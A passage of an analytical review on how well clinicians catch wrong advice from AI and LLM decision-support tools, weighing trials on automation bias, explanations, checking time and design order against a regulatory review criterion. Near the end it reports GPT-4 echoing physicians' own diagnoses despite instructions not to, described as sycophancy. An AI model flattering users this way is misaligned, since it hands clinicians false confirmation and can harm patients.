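The effect of perceived support is less certain because the researchers didn't assign it at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Those already inclined to accept the answer may have read the passage more generously, so the change of mind may have led to the rating rather than the other way around. For every item, the researchers asked physicians to judge the citations independently of whether they believed the answer, but an instruction can't fully separate the two judgments. A proper test would show different physicians the same wrong answer with a supportive-looking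 passage, an irrelevant one, or none.

The groups in which CORA was wrong were also small. The 34.8 percent rate is based on 23 decisions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17.2 to 52.6 percent. The comparison group's interval, 79.2 to 100 percent, doesn't overlap with it, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Other features of the study could have biased the results in either direction. The questions were multiple choice, so CORA's wrong answers were always among the examiner's plausible options, and physicians never had to think of the right answer themselves. The sample included only questions for which CORA's planner had found sufficient evidence, which favoured the tool. But physicians couldn't look up a guideline that CORA had missed, which they could do in a clinic. Experiments in which researchers plant errors in a tool's advice give better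 evidence of how often clinicians catch them.

The study also used an older model, Llama 4 Scout, because a hospital can run it on its own computers. A better model gives wrong advice less often, but this doesn't make its errors easier to recognize. On the dermatology exam questions, GPT-5 was right 93.0 percent of the time as part of CORA and 92.7 percent without any retrieved documents. This suggests that it would have answered most of them correctly from memory, and that the passages mainly gave readers something to check. Retrieval helped more on open-ended questions that the researchers wrote from case reports published after GPT-5's training, raising its score from 77.1 to 80.5 percent.

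### What a citation can settle

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Citations help a physician check whether the source exists and, if she reads the passage, whether it supports the claim. They help her much less in judging whether the source is adequate for her patient.

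Suppose the tool recommends apixaban for the 74-year-old patient and quotes a guideline sentence recommending drugs in apixaban's class over warfarin, an older anticoagulant, for most people with atrial fibrillation. The physician can confirm that the sentence is in the current edition and that the tool quoted it accurately. But the sentence gives her no reason to choose apixaban over another drug in the class. "Most people" also may not include this patient, given the patient's kidney function and other medicines, so apixaban could be a poor choice even though the quotation is exact.

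This is also why a source can support a wrong answer. A passage can describe a disease accurately and give a good reason for a treatment in general, while the patient in the question is an exception. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far in reasoning that no cited source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. Physicians who rated a passage like this as supportive would have read it correctly but misapplied it to the patient.

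The cited source is enough to check some recommendations, such as the apixaban dose, but not the one for the 70-year-old man with six weeks of fever. If the tool cites an accurate passage on giant cell arteritis and nothing on endocarditis or lymphoma, the physician has to search for the evidence on those herself.

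## How well do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Only a small share of the decisions in the CORA study tested whether physicians could catch a wrong answer. Other researchers have planted errors in the advice and counted how often clinicians followed them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two reviews of decision support software that predates LLMs, such as programs that interpret heart tracings or advise on drugs. Goddard and colleagues (2012) collected studies of "negative consultations", in which a clinician gives up a right answer for the software's wrong one, and found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Lyell and Coiera (2017) pooled experiments and found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26 percent more likely. Clinicians in these studies rejected much of the wrong advice, but they also made mistakes they would not have made alone.

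### False suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

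| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was, an error that can lead to a biopsy for a healthy woman.

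The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. The researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60 percent of these images correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but that the size of the effect in routine screening is unknown.

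Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it is relevant here because software that misses a cancer gives no rationale for clinicians to review.

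### Physicians who had trained to use AI

A physician who knows how LLMs fail might be harder to mislead. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 such physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

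Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case, they could consult ChatGPT's recommendations (from GPT-4o), conventional resources or both. The 22 physicians in the control group got unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, judging the accuracy of the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

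| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, and the six cases were equally hard, the whole gap came from the flawed cases. The treatment group would then have ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62 percent of the flawed cases, compared with about 90 percent for the control group. So they probably avoided the planted error more often than not. Some may have avoided it because they didn't look at the advice, since NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for physicians, reports that only about 70 percent of participants in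 each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial is a better model of LLM use than the mammogram experiment because the advice was written text and the physicians could ignore the tool or consult other sources, as they can in a clinic. However, half the cases contained a serious error, which is a high rate. Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can show that training did not prevent the harm, but not whether training reduced it.

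### Does it matter that the advice came from a machine?

Qazi and colleagues attributed the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning, so the result may not be automation bias. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a colleague, or reads a false test result in the chart, will also reason worse. To show automation bias, researchers would have to find that physicians rely too much on wrong advice because it comes from an automated system.

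The trial cannot settle this, because it lacked the groups that could separate the explanations.

| Missing group | What it would have revealed |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians working without AI | Whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice |
| Physicians given the same errors as a colleague's opinion | Whether errors mislead more when they come from an AI |

The size of the harm is unclear without a group of physicians who had no LLM help. The control group had error-free help, so its 84.9 percent may be well above what the same physicians would have scored alone. If they would have scored 73 percent alone, about the same as the group given flawed advice, then that advice did no net harm across the six cases. The benefit on the three cases with correct advice would have offset the harm on the three with errors.

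Wrong advice can leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. They were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

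Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether the source of advice matters. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, and two of the eight pieces were wrong. In half of the experiment, the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system, and in the other half from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did about 40 percent better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38 percent better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

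This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but not conclusively. A nonsignificant difference does not prove equality, and the label's effect among the non-radiologists came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08). Gaube and colleagues also used short advice on images, whereas an LLM can write a page of confident argument about a patient. Nobody has shown whether physicians would trust the same page less if a colleague had signed it.

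In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as much. Teaching physicians to distrust AI might therefore change how they rate its advice more than how often they follow it.

The dispute over whether clinicians defer to machines in particular or to confident advice in general matters little for Criterion 4, because they accept bad recommendations either way. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, has cautioned that the assumption that people will review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true".

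The best remedy depends on why clinicians follow wrong advice. If they defer to machines in particular, warnings, training and a less authoritative design might make them more careful, and the FDA has good reason to consider a program's level of automation. If they defer to any plausible advice, those measures address the wrong problem, and it would help more to reduce the number of errors or to have clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the advice.

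The objection could also be used to defend the exemption. The FDA doesn't regulate what one doctor tells another, so perhaps software that misleads physicians no more than colleagues do needs no stricter oversight. But an LLM has no licence, and a flaw in a widely used one can reach thousands of patients before anyone notices that the cases are linked. The comparison shows that clinicians can miss errors in anyone's advice, which is a weak reason to make their review the main protection.

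### Do explanations help clinicians reject bad advice?

Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether clinicians reject bad predictions more often when they can see the basis for them. They randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

| Change from 73.0% unaided accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
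| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanation recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is consistent with no benefit or a moderate one, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the harm.

A clinician could in principle have seen how the biased models went wrong. One model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. These heatmaps marked the irrelevant features that had influenced the prediction, whereas an LLM's paragraph about stroke risk need not be nearly as faithful. The clinicians still did not use the heatmaps to reject the prediction.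 Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A faithful explanation can therefore satisfy the first step of review, showing the basis, but fail at the second, making it understandable.

Explanations in plain language might work better than heatmaps because they are easier to read. In an early test, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced Russian-speaking doctors reviewed about 500 pairs of patient complaints and diagnoses. They judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, first with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later without one. All three agreed with more diagnoses when they had the explanation: 426 instead of 399, 397 instead of 378, and 455 instead of 414.

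The researchers gave the model each diagnosis and asked it to explain why the complaints fitted. Its explanations could not have been the basis of the diagnoses, but they still persuaded doctors. Since the diagnoses came from the patients' real doctors, the extra agreement was not necessarily mistaken. The experiment is stronger evidence on how well doctors review explanations. At least one doctor found an error in 115 of the 388 explanations that the researchers compared, but two or more agreed on an error in only 20. When only one doctor objected, the concern was often valid and the other two had missed it, which matters because usually only one physician reads the explanation in a clinic.

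*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone.

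Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this. The table shows ranges because they counted correct and incorrect explanations separately.

| What radiologists saw | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
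| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept correct answers. That is useful, but it isn't the protection that Criterion 4 assumes. These radiologists also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it didn't. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The researchers argue that this excludes the cases in which the advice could make the most difference, and a separate analysis that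 adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. With only four wrong diagnoses in that group, the experiment is weak evidence of how well reasoning exposes errors.

Radiologists who saw the ranked list did worst, often settling on its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages readers from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4's errors differed across the three groups, and it put the wrong diagnosis first on seven cases in the list format, so some of the gap may reflect harder cases. Even so, the result runs against the FDA's 2022 reasoning that people accept a single answer more readily than a list. A ranked list is also the format that fits the exemption most easily.

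In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood disorders from real admission records, tried again after seeing an LLM's response, and made a third attempt after seeing its chain of thought and analysis. When the response was biased, their second answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise (one confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to nearly 6,000), so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

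*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. It also describes dermatology experiments with explanations, some written by LLMs, in which lay people showed more automation bias and experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Explanations may be more useful to readers who already know enough to criticize them.

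### Why the effects differ so much in size

Rosbach and colleagues found a far smaller effect than the mammogram researchers. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7 percent of the AI-supported assessments, an expert replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one under the AI's influence.

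In both rounds the experts judged half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Most other experiments could not have detected the difference in error size because they scored answers only as right or wrong, whereas an estimate of tumour cells can be slightly or badly off.

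The researchers describe a standard measure of how far advice moves a person:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI estimates 60 percent and she settles on 50, she has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.5. People usually move about 30 percent of the way towards advice, though general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI moved 54 percent. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their first estimate, and that time pressure increased its weight. This can be rational, since independent and well-meant advice deserves about half the weight, but it does harm when the AI is wrong and the pathologist cannot tell.

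The 7 percent figure and the 20 percent accuracy of inexperienced radiologists measure different things. The experiments used different comparisons for wrong advice, and some counted every decision while others counted only decisions where the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Compared wrong advice with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right advice on other images | Accuracy of 20–46% instead of 80–82% |
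| Jabbour and colleagues | No advice | About 62% correct instead of 73% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Right advice on the same cases | Score of 73% instead of 85%, with errors in half the cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The expert's own earlier estimate | 7% of assessments turned from right to wrong |

The share of all decisions that wrong advice spoils is the product of three numbers:

right answers lost = how often the advice is wrong × how often the clinician is right in those cases × how often she then yields

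In the study by Chanda and colleagues, CORA was wrong in 12.5 percent of cases. Physicians had been right on their own in 52 percent of those cases, and they gave way to the tool in 35 percent of the cases where they had been right, so about 2 percent of all decisions were lost. If CORA erred once in a hundred answers and nothing else changed, the loss would fall to about 0.2 percent. A physician who gives way in a third of such cases can therefore look very safe in the overall figures if the tool is rarely wrong. Device testing before sale mostly addresses how often the tool is wrong, whereas Criterion 4 relies on physicians rarely giving way when they are right.

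A lower error rate might also make clinicians less vigilant. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a good tool would give hundreds. None of these experiments measured how well clinicians catch an error after months of reliable advice, the situation accurate LLM tools will create.

How easily clinicians can catch an error depends on the task. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily inspect a region the software has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. That is a hypothesis, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that users defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice did the most damage when the abnormality was somewhere readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

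Expertise usually helps clinicians catch wrong advice, but how much it helps varies widely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Some estimates were deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, wrong estimates cut these residents' accuracy from 92 to 48 percent. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3 percent) as with sound ones (90.7 percent).

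In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists nearly in half, although they had far more training than these residents. The difference is probably due to the task. The residents read written reports that already described the findings, so anyone who knew what those findings implied could see that a risk estimate was absurd. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves and choose between neighbouring categories, where a wrong suggestion can look reasonable. Knowledge protects clinicians when it lets them reach their own answer to compare with the advice, as a cardiologist can for the apixaban dose.

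Individuals also differ within the same specialty. In the X-ray experiment, 28 percent of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28 percent followed both and made the wrong diagnosis. Among the other physicians, 17 percent rejected both and 42 percent got both wrong. Some of those who got both wrong had good overall scores. Nothing that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted who would get both wrong, so a hospital could not easily identify its reliable reviewers in advance.

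The stakes were low in all of these experiments, because no answer affected a patient. A physician deciding on an anticoagulant for a real patient might check more carefully, and she could examine the patient, repeat a test or call a colleague. But she would also have other patients waiting and no researcher watching her. The experiments cannot show which influence is stronger.

Clinicians often doubted the advice that misled them. Physicians in the X-ray experiment felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice, and those diagnosing blood disorders tended to rate the LLM's biased responses as neutral or poor. The junior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 3 out of 5 when the estimate was wrong and 4 when it was right.

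## Do clinicians have time to check, and which designs help them?

A physician can check a recommendation she doubts, but she is probably using the tool partly to save time. A full check means opening the cited sources, finding the relevant passages, comparing them with the chart and looking for evidence the tool left out. Checking the apixaban dose this way takes a minute or two. To check a ranking of three anticoagulants, she would have to read about all three and weigh them for this patient, which is roughly what she would have done without the tool.

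### The cost of checking in a clinic day

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 US physicians who had GPT-4 alongside their usual resources with 25 who had only the usual resources. On written cases that took about nine minutes each, the physicians with GPT-4 were an estimated 82 seconds faster per case. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower.

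Suppose a physician asks a tool ten questions a day and saves 82 seconds on each, after accounting for the time she spends reading the answers. Assume she needs a minute to open a source, find the passage and compare it with the chart. A short passage already on the screen might take her 15 seconds, the average time specialists spent on an AI-written referral report in a trial by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*.

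time gained per day = questions × (time saved per question − time spent checking each answer)

| What she checks for each answer | Checking time per day | Net effect on her day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 min | 13.7 min gained |
| One passage quoted on the screen | 2.5 min | 11.2 min gained |
| One source that she opens | 10 min | 3.7 min gained |
| Three sources that she opens | 30 min | 16.3 min lost |

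On these assumptions, the tool stops saving time once she opens more than 1.4 sources per question. Even if it saved 195 seconds, the most favourable figure in the interval, opening three sources would reduce the saving to 15 seconds.

She could check only some answers, but she would then need a way to tell which ones. Checking also pays off less as the tool improves:

checking time per wrong answer found = time per check / share of answers that are wrong

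A physician who took three minutes per check and never missed an error would need an average of one hour to find each error if 5 percent of answers were wrong, and five hours if 1 percent were wrong. A busy physician with an accurate tool therefore has a sensible reason to stop checking. The FDA's exclusion of time-critical decisions doesn't help her if her schedule is tight but the decision itself isn't urgent.

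The tool may not save time. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial by Goh's group in which physicians using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of AI in medical imaging, notes that in some earlier experiments AI increased the time taken without improving accuracy.

### What clinicians say they check

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. They described several ways of checking its answers:

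- Twelve compared them with guidelines or standard references.
- Nine judged them by their own medical knowledge.
- Six looked at the sources the AI cited.
- Six questioned the AI further.

Twice as many trainees turned to references they already trusted as to the tool's own citations. Checking trusted references is independent review in the ordinary sense, but it takes as long as looking up the answer without AI. Judging an answer from one's own knowledge is quicker, but as one trainee said, to notice a mistake "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge".

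The trainees saw themselves as in control. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". But three admitted that an AI answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so, and nine spoke of a false sense of security. These findings come from 17 volunteers describing their own habits, which people tend to present as more careful than they are.

### What clinicians did with advice in Kenyan clinics

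The best observations of real behaviour come from outside the United States. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024 it added a button to its electronic records that sent the visit notes to GPT-4o and returned advice. Clinicians used the button in 47 percent of consultations between July and September.

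In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. The reviewers found that clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62 percent of them. The reviewers judged some of the advice harmful in 115 consultations, and clinicians acted on it at least partly in 67 of those (58 percent). Of the original notes, 547 contained a safety concern, such as an unsuitable drug, but clinicians removed or reduced the risk after the AI's advice in only 118 (22 percent). In another 362, clinicians carried on as before despite helpful advice from the AI about the problem.

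Much of the difference between 58 and 22 percent may reflect clinicians' tendency to stick with their original plans rather than a preference for bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues later audited the 37 cases with the most serious concerns and found that in most of them the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change their plans to follow good advice. It is also unclear from the records whether clinicians considered the good advice and rejected it, or never read it properly.

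Penda then tested a newer version in a randomized trial, reported by the same team in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The software now checked notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers with the software and 51 without it saw a total of 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

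A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, which warned of critical problems. It rated 92 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. It rated the advice neutral or unsafe in only 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved sound advice. Clinicians in these clinics failed to follow good advice fully far more often than they accepted bad advice.

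Clinical officers in Nairobi have less training than US physicians and work under different conditions, so these rates may not apply to US clinics. GPT-4o is also an old model, but better advice from a newer one would not by itself make clinicians follow it.

### Advice during and before the consultation

Some tools offer advice while the patient is still talking. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 Spanish family physicians, who held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In 140 of the consultations, the physician saw a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggested questions. In the other 120, the software produced the same suggestions but did not show them.

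After adjustment, the physicians included the correct diagnosis among their final three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the copilot and 62.3 percent without it. The physicians without the copilot could not look anything up, so the copilot looks better than it would have against physicians using ordinary references. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the copilot.

When the copilot's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 percent). When the suggestion was wrong but hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4 percent), because physicians and software often make the same mistakes. Only the difference of about 17 points can be due to over-reliance, and it could be chance in a sample this small (p = 0.09). Without hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers may mistake shared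 errors for deference to the AI.

Consultations with the copilot took 35 seconds longer on average, an increase of 10.7 percent. The physicians had to read the suggestions while interviewing patients, so they probably did not examine the reasons for them closely.

In Tao and colleagues' trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals, some patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before their consultation. PreA wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. A specialist who spent one minute checking a suggested diagnosis would have used up most of the time saved.

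Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists had copied the AI. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes by specialists who had seen a PreA report from notes by those who had not, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the AI's content.

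The result makes it unlikely that PreA changed specialists' decisions on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence on whether they caught its errors. If 5 percent of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists accepted a third of those, fewer than 2 percent of the notes would be different, which a classifier could easily miss. When Tao and colleagues compared the reports with the notes, the diagnoses agreed in 67 percent of cases, and most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. Specialists could have copied the matching diagnoses from the reports or reached them on their own.

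### When review removes correct advice

Goh and colleagues ran a trial in late 2023 to test whether GPT-4 would improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The median score per case was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, and its estimated advantage over physicians without it was 16 points. Access to GPT-4 therefore improved physicians' scores very little, even though its answers were better than theirs.

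Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, since the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. Physicians may also have clung to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

The gap between clinicians using AI and AI alone has narrowed in some later trials but has not disappeared. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) reports that clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 percent of difficult kidney cases with AI suggestions and 37.2 percent without them. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1 percent. Clinicians rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions, so most of the remaining gap came from correct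 suggestions that they did not adopt.

This is a difficulty for a safeguard that relies on review, because rejecting right advice can harm the patient. If we assume that a physician who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer, and that one who rejects right advice ends up with a wrong one, review improves on the tool's answers only when:

share of answers that are wrong × share of those she rejects > share of answers that are right × share of those she rejects

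Suppose the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and the physician rejects 60 percent of its wrong answers. Her review then does more good than harm if she rejects fewer than about 6.7 percent of its right answers. If the tool is wrong only 1 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. As tools improve, rejecting even a small share of right answers will do more harm than catching wrong answers does good.

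The trials overstate this problem for real clinics. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and recorded the relevant findings, and LLMs do well with tidy text. In a clinic, physicians will sometimes be right to reject an LLM's recommendation because of something that isn't in the chart.

### Who should answer first

If physicians defer to any plausible advice, forming their own opinion first might help them resist it. Xu and colleagues distinguish designs in which the AI answers before the physician, after the physician, or only on request. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the first two in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They had 70 US physicians work through the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. It gave its own diagnoses and next steps, set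 them beside the physician's, marked where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

In one group, physicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the other, they first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and kept or revised those answers. The initial answers, written without AI, scored 75 percent.

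| | Physician first | AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Physicians who asked the AI nothing further | 33% | 11% |
| Cases in which the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |

Both groups scored above the 75 percent baseline, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in time or in overall score, where the gap was 3 points, but the study was too small to reliably detect a score difference of less than about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient. Among physicians who answered first, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

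The last row of the table, which comes from a sample of 58 cases, shows a weakness in the physician-first design. The AI read the physician's answers before giving its own and often repeated them, despite instructions to disregard them. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes similar effects across eight models, in which a physician's stated reasoning sometimes improved the AI's advice and sometimes made it worse. When the AI repeats a physician's own diagnosis, she may take it for confirmation. Several of the German trainees used AI to reassure themselves about an opinion they had already formed.

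Developers could avoid this problem by having the software send the model only the case, store its answer, and compare that with the physician's answer afterwards. Everett and colleagues relied on an instruction to the model instead, so their trial doesn't show how well the physician-first design works when the AI's opinion is independent of the physician's.

The trial also used no planted errors, so it did not test whether physicians who commit to an answer first are better at rejecting wrong advice, which is the main reason for choosing this design under Criterion 4. Other research favors a different design for overall accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, in which considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing the case from one to the other. Answering first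 takes perhaps a minute per case and gives physicians something to compare with the advice, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them better at catching errors.

### What the screen can make checkable

Developers can also make checking faster, for example by quoting the relevant passage beside each claim so that the physician can see in seconds whether the source supports it. In the CORA study, though, physicians who thought a passage supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. No trial described so far has compared physicians who had quotations with physicians who had the same advice without them.

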